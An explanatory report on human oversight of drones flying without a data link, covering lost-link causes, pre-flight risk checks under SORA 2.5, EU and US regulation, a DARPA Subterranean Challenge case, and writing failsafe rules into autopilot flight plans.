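# Overseeing drones that fly without a data link: checks before the flight, records during it and review after it

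## Flying without a data link: what the operator can no longer do

A drone, or unmanned aerial vehicle, is an aircraft with no pilot on board. Gallo (2023), in *Stochastic High Fidelity Autonomous Fixed Wing Aircraft Flight Simulator*, describes it as part of a system that also includes a controller on the ground and a communications system between the two. That communications system is the data link. *Frequently Used Terms*, a glossary from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, defines it as the connection between the aircraft and the remote pilot's station that allows the pilot to manage the flight. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025) describes links that use direct radio, mobile-phone networks and satellites. Some drones trail a cable instead. The *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2023) from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, separates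 the uplink, which carries commands to the aircraft, from the downlink, which carries the aircraft's status, including its position, speed and attitude, and often live video.

With a working link, the operator has live control, meaning they can see what the drone is doing and change or stop it during the flight. This matters most beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), where the operator cannot see the aircraft directly. Gallo distinguishes remotely controlled aircraft, which need a continuous stream of commands, from autonomous aircraft, whose on-board computers carry out a mission uploaded earlier. If contact breaks, an autonomous aircraft continues without it until the flight ends or contact returns.

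When a drone flies without a data link, people have to oversee it before and after the flight. They make decisions and run tests before take-off, the aircraft enforces some of those decisions and keeps a record during the flight, and people study the record after landing. Whether this amounts to oversight or only to careful preparation depends on what the operator loses without the link.

People in the field often describe the human role by its place in a decision loop. In *The unseen hand*, Marchbank reports how Mitchell Bannink, chief remote pilot at the University of Adelaide, distinguishes three arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person makes the decisions at every stage of the flight. A human on the loop does not steer all the time but can take over. With the human out of the loop, the drone flies without intervention and reports back only when the operation is complete. These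 labels usually describe how a system is designed, but a broken link can move a flight from either of the first two arrangements to the third within seconds.

European rules use two different tests for autonomy. The European Union (2025) defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* (2020), from the Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), bases the distinction on what the drone can do. An autonomous drone uses artificial intelligence to cope with unforeseen emergencies, while an automatic drone flies a predetermined route and needs a pilot who can take over when something happens that it was not programmed to handle. When a pre-programmed drone flies in a valley without radio cover, its operation is autonomous on a literal reading of the law, but the drone itself may be only automatic, the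 kind for which EASA considers the pilot essential.

### Why a flight may have no link

Terrain is the cause of a lost link that an operator can most easily foresee. *A Requirements-Driven Platform for Validating Field Operations of Small Uncrewed Aerial Vehicles* (2023) lists three ways to lose contact: the drone flies out of range, an obstacle blocks the signal, or electromagnetic interference disrupts it. Obstacles are a particular problem for aircraft that fly low. *Requirements and Technologies Towards UAM* (2020), which covers communications for low-flying urban aircraft, reports that a blockage can weaken the signal by up to several tens of decibels, enough to sever a link. A loss of 30 dB leaves one thousandth of the signal power.

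A drone can be outside effective control even when it is within the area shown on a coverage map. The Sierra Leone Civil Aviation Authority's *Part 10F Communication Systems and Procedures Relating to Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (2024), which brings ICAO's standards into national rules, defines the coverage area to include places where the signal arrives but the service falls short of the required quality.

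The same rules count excessive delay as an interruption, as well as outright loss. Delay grows with distance. A command relayed through a geostationary satellite, some 36,000 km up, takes about a quarter of a second to arrive, and the picture showing its effect takes about as long to come back. A drone flying at 15 m/s covers about 7 m in that half second, which is tolerable when choosing a new route but poor for avoiding a cable. Signals to the Ingenuity helicopter on Mars took minutes to arrive, which made live control impossible.

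Equipment also fails. Alan Hobbs, a human factors researcher at San Jose State University and NASA, told Marchbank that no link can be fully effective all of the time. Marchbank also recounts the loss of an RQ-4B Global Hawk, a large US Air Force surveillance drone, on 6 August 2021. Its ground workstation locked up 14 hours into the flight. The aircraft was pre-set to return to base after such a failure, but the pilot did not sever the remaining link, and the aircraft arrived too high. It attempted a missed approach (breaking off the landing to try again), missed the runway and flew into the ground north of the base. Air Force investigators found that if the pilot had severed the link, the aircraft would have followed the published descent procedure and made a normal approach. That procedure apparently depended on the link being completely cut.

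Jamming, the deliberate transmission of interference, can disrupt the data link or cut it completely. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) notes that small drones often share their frequencies with Wi-Fi and other consumer devices, so even a moderately powerful jammer can corrupt much of the traffic or stop it entirely. Jamming is routine in military flying in Ukraine. An operator may also switch the link off on purpose, because anyone with a suitable receiver can locate a drone that transmits.

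### Lost link and planned silence

A lost link is an unplanned break in the data link during a flight. Planned silence is a flight, or part of one, that the operator knows in advance will have no link, whether by choice or necessity. For example, if a valley wall blocks the signal, the silence can be planned only if someone surveyed the wall before the flight.

International standards require the system to enter a lost-link state only when an interruption lasts too long, according to a conference document of the ITU, the United Nations agency for radio spectrum. The drone then starts a lost-link procedure that the operator set beforehand. Depending on the autopilot's configuration, it may hover, return home or make a forced landing, according to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)*. The operator cannot choose where the procedure starts, and a straight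 return that is safe from one point on a route may cross a ridge from another.

When a flight without a link is planned, the operator knows in advance where the link will drop and where it will return. In the example flight, which is invented, an inspection drone weighing 8 kg and measuring 1.5 m across follows a pipeline for 12 km along a valley at 15 m/s and lands at the far end. There is no radio cover from km 3 to km 9. In still air the flight takes 800 seconds, with a link for the first 200, none for the next 400 and a link again for the last 200. The operator makes 40 such flights a month, so the drone flies without a link for nearly four and a half hours a month.

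The operator knows where the drone will be out of contact, so they can survey and test those 6 km in advance and write limits specifically for them. The ordinary lost-link procedure also needs changing, because a drone instructed to return on loss of contact would turn round at km 3 on every illustrative flight. The flight plan (everything loaded before take-off that fixes what the drone may do) therefore has to separate the expected loss of contact from a fault, for instance by suspending the return instruction between km 3 and km 9 and restoring it after that.

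Because the operator already expects to be out of contact, they may not notice a radio failure at km 5 until km 9, when contact fails to resume. The operator can prepare fully for the absence of contact, but what else may happen during those 400 seconds remains as uncertain as on any other flight.

*UAV Traffic Management* (2022), a survey of communication security, accepts that an autonomous drone will continue its mission under jamming, but calls losing command and video for more than a few seconds unacceptable in BVLOS flight. The 400-second silence in the example is roughly a hundred times longer. The survey's concern is the danger to other aircraft in an emergency, which it expects detect-and-avoid systems (on-board equipment for sensing and evading traffic) to reduce. The objection applies even to a planned silence, and its weight depends on what else flies in the valley and how well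 the drone can avoid it.

### Noticing, judging and intervening

In live control, the operator notices that something may be wrong, judges whether it matters and what to do, and intervenes. A partial failure of the data link removes only some of these abilities. If only the downlink fails, the operator can still send commands, but without receiving data from the drone. If only the uplink fails, the operator can still watch and judge but cannot intervene.

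Suppose a gust carries the drone towards a hillside at km 5 of the illustrative flight. With a link, the pilot sees the slope grow in the video, decides the margin is too thin and commands a climb. Without one, somebody must have made that judgement before take-off by drawing a geofence, a boundary in space that is stored on board and that the drone must not cross. A runtime monitor, on-board software that checks the drone's behaviour against stated limits, detects the danger instead of the pilot. A fallback, a simple and well-tested action such as a climb, replaces the pilot's command.

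Each substitute is narrower than the function it replaces. The monitor can check measurements only against limits set in advance, and only as well as the sensors allow. If the drone's estimate of its own position has drifted by 60 m, the geofence check may pass while the drone approaches a slope. A pilot watching the video could see the slope even if the position estimate was wrong. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes the constant link as the pilot's means of knowing that the drone is on its predetermined path. Without the link, the drone's own estimate may be the only information about its position. Designers and testers also have to state the operating conditions (terrain, weather, light, traffic and interference) for which they built and tested the aircraft, because nobody has judged in advance how it should fly outside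 them.

Some of what the monitor misses will be in the flight log, the stored record of states, sensor data, decisions and faults. In the post-flight review, which determines whether and how the drone flies again, an analyst can compare the video with the recorded track and find the drift, but only after the drone has hit or missed the slope. The review can change only later flights, so it is a way to oversee a series of flights rather than any single one.

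The value of review depends on how many flights are in the series and how quickly the findings are applied. The review delay is the number of further flights made before the findings take effect. At 40 flights a month, if a finding takes three days to act on, about four more flights take place first, and each may have the same fault. Reviewing the flight of a drone that flies only once does not help that drone, but it may help the next one of its type.

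In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction between monitoring and intervention for AI oversight in general. Monitoring is the ongoing observation of a system's behaviour and outputs against benchmarks such as performance thresholds, legal standards or professional norms. Intervention is the action people take when monitoring reveals a risk, from correcting an output or halting a process to redesigning the system. Monitoring requires that the information be available and that overseers detect it and interpret it correctly. Intervention requires that overseers have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and that the action be feasible in the situation.

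If both channels fail in flight, the operator can no longer receive information from the drone or control it. Better training and screens improve detection, interpretation and skill, but they cannot restore either channel. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives four necessary conditions for effective oversight: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) explains causal power as the ability to influence the system in ways relevant to one's goals, and epistemic access as sufficient knowledge of the system, its state and the possible interventions. Without a data link, even an attentive and well-meaning operator lacks causal power and epistemic access, and so cannot oversee the drone effectively during the flight.

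Gaube and colleagues, however, extend oversight beyond the moment of action. They distinguish three layers. In the real-time layer, people correct single outputs before harm occurs. In the systemic layer, people recalibrate or redesign the system to prevent future harm. The compliance layer is for enforcing rules and contracts. Their worked examples are hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, so applying the layers to drones extends their work. Under this scheme, the illustrative flight has no real-time oversight between km 3 and km 9, and post-flight review belongs to the systemic layer.

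It is harder to say whether fallbacks count as human oversight. Gaube and colleagues allow for interventions whose type people determine in advance, through policies or guidelines, but their definition of oversight still requires people to monitor and intervene. A fallback that software triggers with nobody watching does not quite meet that definition, since people act only before take-off, when they choose and test the fallback. Gaube and colleagues also mention a need for guardrails before deployment where real-time oversight may be infeasible, which they call anticipatory oversight. Their example is systems of many interacting AI components, but a drone out of contact has much the same need.

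They also warn of arrangements that give people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm. A duty pilot listed as responsible for the stretch without a data link would be in that position. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than participants who had one. The experiment varied choice rather than radio contact, so its findings apply only loosely here. Still, they are a reason to place responsibility for km 3 to km 9 with whoever approved the flight and its limits, since that person had a choice.

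### Team CoSTAR's drones underground

The Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, provides a short real case of the whole cycle of checks, records and review. Teams of robots searched tunnels, caves and underground structures for target objects. Team CoSTAR, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and partner institutions, brought two drones, Aquila and Proxima, to the final in a Kentucky cavern in September 2021. Each weighed less than 6 kg and could fly for about 20 minutes. *An Addendum to NeBula* (Agha, Otsu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team designed both drones on the assumption that contact would fail at any significant distance from the staging area.

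The operator gave each drone its mission in the staging area or while the drone was still in sight. Proxima received a sequence of waypoints forming a rough path, and Aquila received a single distant goal. The drone then flew out of sight and lost contact. Proxima turned for home after the last waypoint, when the battery fell to 40%, or when a timer ran out. The team set the timer by dividing the distance to the goal by the intended speed and multiplying by a safety factor. With an illustrative speed of 2 m/s and a factor of 2, the timer for a goal 100 m away would be 100 seconds. Proxima landed where it was if the software could no longer estimate its position.

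After a drone returned, the crew retrieved its logs on a removable drive. Computers at the base station searched the recorded images for target objects, and the operator approved or rejected each find. Neither drone had a graphics processor to search the images in flight, so returning was critical to scoring. A ground robot that got stuck could still contribute because it could send its finds by radio.

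In the one run of the final that went to plan, the robots together scored only 11 points in 30 minutes, 55% of the objects available. The single drone in that run got stuck after 60 m. It was out of contact, so no operator could help it, and because the search had to wait for its return, the team could not use anything it had recorded as long as it stayed there.

This review also had a narrower purpose than deciding whether a drone may fly again, because it looked for objects in the images and not for faults in the flying. The team could have fitted fresh batteries and flown the drones a second time but did not, and Agha and colleagues give the delay of offline processing as one of several reasons. The team had a better opportunity to learn from one flight and change the next when it tested Proxima's positioning software earlier, in more than 70 flights in the Los Angeles subway and a Kentucky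 cave.

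## Deciding whether a flight may go without a link

Team CoSTAR lost points when its drone got stuck in the Kentucky cavern, but an inspection drone that fails over an inhabited valley could injure a walker or collide with a helicopter. Someone therefore has to decide before take-off whether the flight should go ahead, and often has to justify that decision to an aviation authority.

### A go/no-go procedure

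The operator can take the decision in five steps:

1. List who and what the drone could harm. On the illustrative flight this means people near the route, crewed aircraft, the pipeline, and dry grass that a damaged battery could set alight.
2. Separate the harm that someone could repair from the harm that nobody could.
3. Estimate how much the scene can change between the operator's last look and the end of the silence.
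4. Check that the drone could stop safely from every point on the silent stretch.
5. If any check fails, find out whether a partial link would restore the missing ability. If it would not, reroute or cancel the flight.

The operator can rely more on post-flight review when the possible harm can be repaired. A drone can be replaced and a dented valve fixed, so it may be reasonable to fly, see what goes wrong and correct it. If the flight could harm people or crewed aircraft, the operator needs good evidence from surveys and tests before the first flight, because a death can't be reversed.

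During the illustrative flight's 400 seconds without a link, a person walking at 1.4 m/s covers 560 m and a helicopter at 60 m/s covers 24 km. An operator who sees an empty valley when the drone reaches km 3 therefore has some evidence about walkers further along the route, but almost none about helicopters.

The operator can also estimate the chance that something enters the strip around the silent stretch during a flight. Suppose a few weeks of camera footage show that a person, vehicle or aircraft enters once every ten hours on average, at random times. The chance of at least one arrival during a silence of length T is 1 − e^(−T/τ), where τ is the average time between arrivals. With T at 400 seconds and τ at 36,000 seconds, the chance is about 1.1% per flight. Over a month of 40 flights it is about 36%, and over three such months about 74%. If something arrives once an hour instead, the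 chance is over 10% on each flight, and at least one arrival in a month is nearly certain. Most arrivals would be harmless, because harm also requires the drone to fail or come too close. But an operator who plans to repeat a flight should consider the chance over the whole series, and should decide what chance is acceptable before looking at the footage.

A safe stop is a place the drone can reach with its remaining energy and working sensors, and where it can land without endangering anyone. Suppose a survey of the illustrative route finds clear landing places 1 km apart. At 15 m/s, a drone that can turn back is never more than 33 seconds (500 m) from one, but a drone that can only continue forwards may need 67 seconds. If the route also follows a road for 600 m, the drone has no safe place directly below it for 40 seconds, so the operator may prefer to move the route. Hovering is at best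 a temporary stop, because it drains the battery and the drone cannot regain contact while the valley wall is in the way.

All of this assumes that the drone can still fly. If its motors fail, it comes down wherever it is, and the operator has to assess that risk separately by looking at how many people are underneath.

### What a partial link restores

An operator who cannot have full contact can often have some. The options differ in how much they let the operator see and change.

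| Option | What the operator can see | What the operator can change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay on a mast or second drone | Live video and status | Everything | The relay can fail, and a second drone adds its own risk |
| Satellite | Status, and video if capacity allows | Route, height, speed or a stop | Terrain can block the satellite |
| Short scheduled messages | Position, battery and faults at intervals | Nothing, or a stop if messages go both ways | The information is old |
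| Stop command only | Nothing | A stop | The operator must learn of the danger from elsewhere |
| Cable | Live video and status | Everything | The cable can snag or break |

A relay restores the most oversight. A mast on the ridge would provide a link along the stretch that now has no link, so the trip would become an ordinary beyond-visual-line-of-sight (BVLOS) flight. One mast would serve all 40 flights a month in our example. A relay drone makes more sense for a single job, but somebody has to fly it, and it puts another aircraft over the valley.

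Satellite links work better in open country than in deep valleys. At 60° north, a geostationary satellite is at most about 22° above the southern horizon, so a valley wall that reaches higher than the satellite, as seen from the drone, will block it. Satellites in low orbit pass overhead and cause less delay, but because they move, the connection may be intermittent in a narrow valley.

Short messages need very little capacity. About 20 bytes can hold a time, a position, a height, a speed, a battery level and a fault code. If the illustrative drone sends such a message every minute, it flies 900 m between messages, and the operator may learn of a fault almost a minute late. That is soon enough to send a recovery team or warn a helicopter base, but too late to steer the drone away from a hillside. Alternatively, the drone could climb above the ridge at km 6, exchange messages and descend again.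 This splits the 400 seconds into two periods of about 200 seconds without a link, but it uses some battery and briefly puts the drone at a height where it is more likely to meet other aircraft.

A stop command lets the operator intervene again, but doesn't give them the information to judge when to do so. It is useful if somebody else knows of the danger, for example a worker at km 5 with a telephone, or an air traffic service that knows a rescue helicopter is on its way. It also suits an operator who has switched off the drone's transmitter to avoid detection, because the drone can listen for a command without sending anything. The drone has to verify who sent the command, or an outsider could bring it down. The operator also still needs the survey of landing places, because the command helps only if the drone can stop safely.

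A cable resists jamming and works behind hills, so military operators in Ukraine have flown drones on spools of optical fibre many kilometres long. The drawback for repeated civil flights is that the fibre stays on the ground unless a crew collects it. The illustrative drone lands at the far end of the valley, so 40 flights would leave 480 km of uncollected fibre every month.

The right choice depends on which check failed. If the concern is people under the route, the operator needs to see them, which requires a relay, a cable or a satellite channel with enough capacity for video. If the concern is a helicopter that others can track, being able to send a stop command may be enough.

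### SORA 2.5, the European risk method

European authorities generally assess such flights with SORA, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment. JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, published version 2.5 in 2024, and EASA adopted it in 2025 as an accepted way to meet the EU's rule on risk assessment. The method has ten steps. The operator describes the operation (step 1), assesses the risk to people on the ground (steps 2 and 3) and to other aircraft (steps 4 to 6), and combines the two into one level (step 7). That level determines much of what the operator must show about containment (step 8) and about the drone, crew and procedures (step 9). The operator then assembles the evidence for the authority (step 10).

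#### Ground risk

The ground-risk score depends on the drone's width, its maximum speed and the number of people who live or gather beneath it. These are the columns of the published table for smaller drones:

| People per km² | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled ground area | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fewer than 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Fewer than 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
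| Fewer than 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Fewer than 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Fewer than 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

A controlled ground area is one where the operator can ensure that only people involved in the operation are present. The illustrative drone is 1.5 m across, too wide for the first column even though it cruises slowly enough. It belongs in the 3 m column if its maximum speed is at most 35 m/s. Its 8 kg mass does not affect its place in the table.

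The operator then needs the population density. Under SORA, the area considered includes the space where the drone is meant to fly, a margin for handling problems, and a buffer where it could fall. A simple rule makes the buffer at least as wide as the drone's height above the ground. If the illustrative drone may climb to 100 m, a 50 m margin and a 100 m buffer on each side of the route make a strip 300 m wide. Over 12 km, the strip covers 3.6 km², ignoring the ends. With seven people living there, the average density is just under 2 per km², which would give a score of 3.

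But SORA uses the highest density in the strip, so the score depends on the size of the map's squares. Suppose four of the seven people live in one farmhouse. On a map with 200 m squares, the square containing the farmhouse covers 0.04 km² and has a density of 100 people per km², so the score rises to 5. On a map with 1 km squares, the density is 4 per km² and the score is 3 again. SORA has guidance on matching the squares to the flying height, with smaller squares for lower flights, so the operator cannot simply pick the map that gives the lower score. Moving the route a few hundred metres away from the farmhouse would be a better way to reduce it.

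SORA also allows reductions:

- one or two points if buildings would shelter most people
- one or two for restricting the time or place of the flight so that fewer people are at risk
- one for watching the ground during the flight and steering away from people
- one or two for making an impact less harmful, for instance with a parachute

The reductions each have conditions, and the operator cannot combine them all. A one-point reduction for shelter lowers the score at the farmhouse from 5 to 4. The reduction for watching the ground is difficult to claim on a silent flight, because the drone would have to spot people and steer around them by itself.

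#### Air risk

SORA sorts airspace into four classes, from ARC-a, where a drone is very unlikely to meet a crewed aircraft, to ARC-d, where an encounter is most likely. A flight below about 150 m over countryside, in airspace that air traffic controllers do not manage, normally starts in ARC-b. A BVLOS flight in ARC-b needs some way to detect and avoid other aircraft. If a pilot commands the avoidance, the drone has to respond within five seconds, so 400 seconds without a link, 80 times that limit, is too long.

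This is where SORA most clearly conflicts with planning to fly without a link. The operator can resolve the conflict with on-board equipment that detects and avoids traffic, or by showing that the airspace belongs in ARC-a, for instance because the authority has reserved it for the flight.

The ground and air scores together determine the SAIL (specific assurance and integrity level), which runs from I to VI. With an air score of ARC-b, a ground score of 3 gives SAIL II and a ground score of 4 gives SAIL III. At each higher level, the operator has to provide more evidence, and from more independent sources.

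#### Containment and the data link

The containment step deals with a drone that leaves its planned space. The operator has to consider who lives within the distance the drone could fly from that space in three minutes at full speed, or within 5 km if that is greater. At 15 m/s the illustrative drone would cover 2.7 km, so the 5 km minimum applies, and a town 4 km from the route counts. If the drone does leave its planned space, the flight has to end immediately. A pilot cannot order that without a link, so the drone must be able to end the flight on its own.

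SORA also sets operational safety objectives, one of which concerns the data link. From SAIL II upwards, the operator has to show that the link performs well enough for the intended operation and that the pilot can monitor its performance continuously. The required level of proof is low at SAIL II and III, medium at SAIL IV and high above that. An operator planning to fly without a link between km 3 and km 9 can argue that the operation does not rely on one there, but will find it much harder to explain how the pilot would meet the continuous monitoring requirement on that stretch. The national authority has to decide whether to accept the argument.

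SORA treats lost-link procedures more favourably. Under its definition, an operation is out of control when its outcome depends largely on luck or when its contingency procedures cannot deal with the situation. A drone that loses contact and carries out a tested procedure is therefore still under control, even though no person is controlling it.

SORA has no separate score for flying without a link. The example drone gets the same initial ground score whether its operator has perfect contact or none. The missing link affects the result only through the reductions to that score, the avoidance of other aircraft, containment and the safety objectives. Two flights can therefore have the same SAIL even if one operator is much more able to intervene than the other.

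### What EU law requires

The EU divides drone flights into the open, specific and certified categories. The open category is for low-risk flights, generally within the pilot's sight, and EASA's guidance rules out autonomous operation in it. A 12 km flight along a valley would normally fall into the specific category, where the operator needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment such as SORA.

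Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947, which sets the operating rules, requires a remote pilot in the specific category to avoid collisions with crewed aircraft. The pilot must also end the flight if continuing it would endanger other aircraft, people, animals, the environment or property. Both duties are hard to fulfil without a link. The regulation nevertheless allows autonomous operations, for which the operator does not have to designate a pilot for each flight but must properly allocate the pilot's tasks for every phase of it. The operator must also keep records of operations, including unusual occurrences, for at least three years.

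EASA's guidance excludes from autonomous operations any phase in which the pilot cannot intervene because the command link has been lost or emergency procedures are under way. This fits an unexpected loss of link well, but it is unclear whether it covers a planned radio gap, since there was never a link to lose between km 3 and km 9. If it does not, a literal reading would make the flight through the gap an autonomous operation. The operator would do well to describe the gap openly in the application and have the authority settle the question in the authorisation.

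The logging and human oversight requirements in the EU's AI Act do not apply directly to the AI that flies a civil drone. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and Article 14 requires their design to let people oversee them, including by interrupting them with a stop button or something similar. But the Act lists civil aviation law, including the EU's rules for the design and production of drones, in Section B of its Annex I. Under Article 2(2), most of the Act does not apply to AI systems that count as high-risk because they belong to products covered by the laws in that section. Article 108 instead amends the EU's main aviation regulation so that the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain new aviation rules on AI safety components. Logging and oversight duties could therefore apply to drones later,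 through aviation law.

The exemption covers the drone as an aviation product, but not every AI system on board. Annex III of the Act separately lists high-risk uses, including some biometric identification and safety components in the supply of gas. If the operator of the illustrative drone used an AI system to detect leaks as a safety component of the gas supply, Articles 12 and 14 could apply to that system once the high-risk duties take effect. They would still not apply to the software that steers the drone.

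The AI Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. EU aviation law also excludes military flights, so neither the operating rules nor the Act governs whether an armed drone may fly without a link.

### What US law requires, and what Part 108 would change

In the United States, Part 107 governs most commercial flights by small drones and requires the pilot to keep the aircraft in sight. Most commercial flights beyond visual line of sight therefore need an individual waiver (Badgi, 2026, *Beyond Line of Sight*). Pilot Institute, a training company, gives the example of a pipeline operator who has to manage 20 waivers.

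A waiver for BVLOS flight does not necessarily permit a planned stretch without a link. Part 107 separately requires the pilot to be able to direct the aircraft, and it does not list that requirement among the rules the FAA may waive. Mondaq's *FAA Moves To Activate Section 927 Waiver Authority* (2026) describes a notice of 1 April 2026 on a broader power that Congress gave the FAA in 2024. This power lets the agency waive any regulation for a drone operation that is consistent with aviation safety. The cases the FAA considers suitable include limited tests in closed environments, so an operator might be able to use such a waiver to test a stretch without a link before flying it regularly.

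Part 108 would replace BVLOS waivers with permits for lower-risk operations and certificates for higher-risk ones. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025 (FAA, 2025), and Congress allowed 16 months from that date for a final rule. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December 2026, four days before the deadline, that the final text had been under White House review since 10 July. The proposal therefore indicates what the FAA intends, but operators cannot yet rely on it.

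#### Link loss

According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the proposal would require operators to ensure adequate communications coverage where they fly and to have procedures for losing contact. The illustrative operator could easily meet the second requirement. The first is harder because half the route has no coverage, so the operator would have to persuade the FAA that this was adequate or fill the gap.

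The type of link allowed would also depend on how many people were nearby. According to Pilot Institute, an operator flying within a mile of a group of ten or more people could not use radio links covered by Part 15 of the US communications rules, which applies to unlicensed equipment such as Wi-Fi. If the pipeline runs near a village, the operator might therefore be unable to use the cheapest radios for the parts of the flight that have a link.

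Operators would have to report losses of communication to the FAA. The fact sheet does not distinguish between losing a link unexpectedly and planning to fly without one. If both had to be reported, the illustrative operator would send 40 reports a month about the same hillside, and a real radio failure could easily go unnoticed among them.

The proposal does have one advantage for pipeline operators, who could fly what the FAA calls shielded operations, within 50 feet (about 15 m) of a pipeline and with its owner's permission. DroneXL (2025), a drone news site, reports that these flights would not need to detect and avoid other aircraft, since crewed aircraft rarely come so close to infrastructure. That would remove much of the difficulty that SORA creates for the silent stretch. But the drone would have to stay within the 15 m, and a position error of 60 m, like the one considered earlier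 for the illustrative flight, would take it well outside without anyone knowing.

#### People and controls

The FAA proposes two main roles. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety and security of the whole operation. A flight coordinator would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. The fact sheet presents both roles as required for certificated operators, but DroneXL points out that the proposal requires a flight coordinator only if the manufacturer's operating instructions call for one. If the FAA accepted a design without a coordinator, the drone could fly with nobody monitoring it, whether or not it had a data link.

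A coordinator, where there is one, would have limited control. The proposal calls for simplified user interaction, which rules out designs that depend on a stick, throttle or joystick. In the passages that DroneXL quotes, the FAA would allow buttons, knobs and touchscreens for simple commands such as a change of speed, height or heading. The drone would carry out the manoeuvre and keep itself stable.

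The FAA also proposes to move some responsibilities from individuals to organisations. This suits flights without a link, where the company, rather than the coordinator, makes the choices that matter.

#### Records

Operators would record the date, time, duration, purpose, path and landing place of each flight, along with the aircraft used and the personnel assigned. They would also keep records of mechanical problems, maintenance and training. According to Pilot Institute, operators would have ten days to report certain events, and manufacturers would have to collect flight data and keep it for at least two years. The operator's records would identify the flight and the people responsible, but a reviewer would also need the detailed data from the aircraft to find out why the drone turned at km 5.

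### Is the link a safety requirement?

Regulators have good reason to treat the link as part of a drone's safety equipment, because a person with a working link can respond to something that nobody foresaw when preparing the flight. In *Spectrum Rules and Policies for the Operation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2023), the FCC, the American communications regulator, sought comment on giving drone operators access to licensed frequencies between 5,030 and 5,091 MHz, because safety-critical control links need to be reliable. SORA's requirements for the link and the FAA's proposed coverage rule rest on much the same view.

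The opposing argument is that on-board systems can now do most of what the pilot used to do, and often sooner. The experts in Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* expect benefits from missions with little or no supervision, including automated inspections of infrastructure. The FAA partly agrees, observing in the preamble to Part 108 that the industry increasingly relies on technology rather than human intervention to keep flights safe. So it would require operators to maintain link coverage but restrict what the person using the link can do.

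The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry groups and many operators object to that restriction and warned the FAA that its proposal would effectively exclude traditional pilot-in-the-loop control. DroneXL (2025) published a counter-proposal that would keep a certificated pilot in the loop on low-risk BVLOS flights, either steering manually or supervising a simple programmed route. The University of Notre Dame's *Building the Bridge to the Autonomous Sky* gives the example of a drone that flies a set pattern over a wildfire while a person adjusts its path in response to the crew on the ground.

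A drone needs its link more near a wildfire than along a pipeline because the scene changes faster. Near a fire, the wind can shift and crews can move within seconds, and the most important instructions may not be decided until after takeoff. A pipeline in a remote valley may look the same all day, so on-board autonomy can reasonably replace more of the link there, provided that the drone can avoid other aircraft and stop safely by itself. An operator who says that autonomy makes the link unnecessary should be able to show this for the particular route, since a drone that flies well may still be unable to recognise a rescue helicopter or a group of walkers.

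Part 108 could also make partial links more attractive. A command to change speed, height or heading takes only a few bytes. If flight coordinators are allowed to send little else, a low-bandwidth satellite channel could carry nearly all their commands, although it might not carry the video they would need to decide when to send one.

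## Writing the operator's decisions into the flight plan

Once an authority has approved a flight that includes a stretch without a data link, the operator has to turn their judgement into instructions that an autopilot (the software that flies the aircraft) can follow. For example, they have to write down how strong a wind is too strong, for how long, and what the drone should do about it.

A usable rule needs something the drone can measure, a threshold and an action. It also needs a condition that ends the action, which is easy to forget. "Turn back in bad weather" contains only the action. For the illustrative flight, with invented values, the rules might look like this:

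| What a pilot would decide in flight | Rule in the flight plan |
|---|---|
| Where to fly | Follow the surveyed route at 15 m/s, never above 100 m |
| How far to stray | Hold at an inner geofence; end the flight at an outer one |
| When it has taken too long | Divert if the drone has not reached km 9 within 500 seconds of passing km 3 |
| Whether the battery will last | Always keep at least one surveyed landing site within reach |
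| What else the drone may do | Slow down, or hover once for up to 30 seconds to retake a blurred picture |
| What it may not do | Leave the corridor to inspect something, make a second pass, or fly below 30 m except to land |
| When to give up | Wind above 8 m/s for 10 seconds, a doubtful position estimate, or a dead camera |
| What to do when contact returns | Send status first, and keep to the current action until the operator confirms a new one |

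Camera failure is on the list because a pilot would see the blank picture and realise that the flight no longer had a purpose. Without such a rule, a drone would fly the remaining kilometres, with all their risks, for nothing. Specifying permitted and forbidden actions matters most for armed drones, where advance control directives extend the idea to the use of force, but it is also necessary for an inspection drone whose software can choose its own camera angles.

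Leaving a setting at its default is also a decision. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, part of the manual for a widely used open-source autopilot, covers most of the rules above, but the maximum flight time, the response to high wind and the inner geofence are off until the operator switches them on.

PX4's development version has an inner geofence because the ordinary one acts only after the drone has crossed it. The drone needs room to stop between the two. PX4's formula for the minimum distance for a multirotor is v²/2a, where v is speed and a is braking rate. If the illustrative drone brakes at 3 m/s² and heads straight for the boundary at 15 m/s, it needs 37.5 m. With a 5 m/s tailwind it needs 67 m, and a position error of 60 m brings the total to 127 m. The 50 m margin in the earlier ground-risk calculation is therefore enough only in still air with good positioning. Otherwise,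 the operator would have to either widen the margin and count the people in the wider strip, or make the drone fly more slowly near the edge.

### Choosing a lost-link procedure

PX4 and ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, offer much the same responses to a lost link: return, wait, continue, land on the spot or divert to another site. Both respond only after a set time. For multirotors and helicopters, ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe* gives a default of 5 seconds, in which the illustrative drone would fly 75 m.

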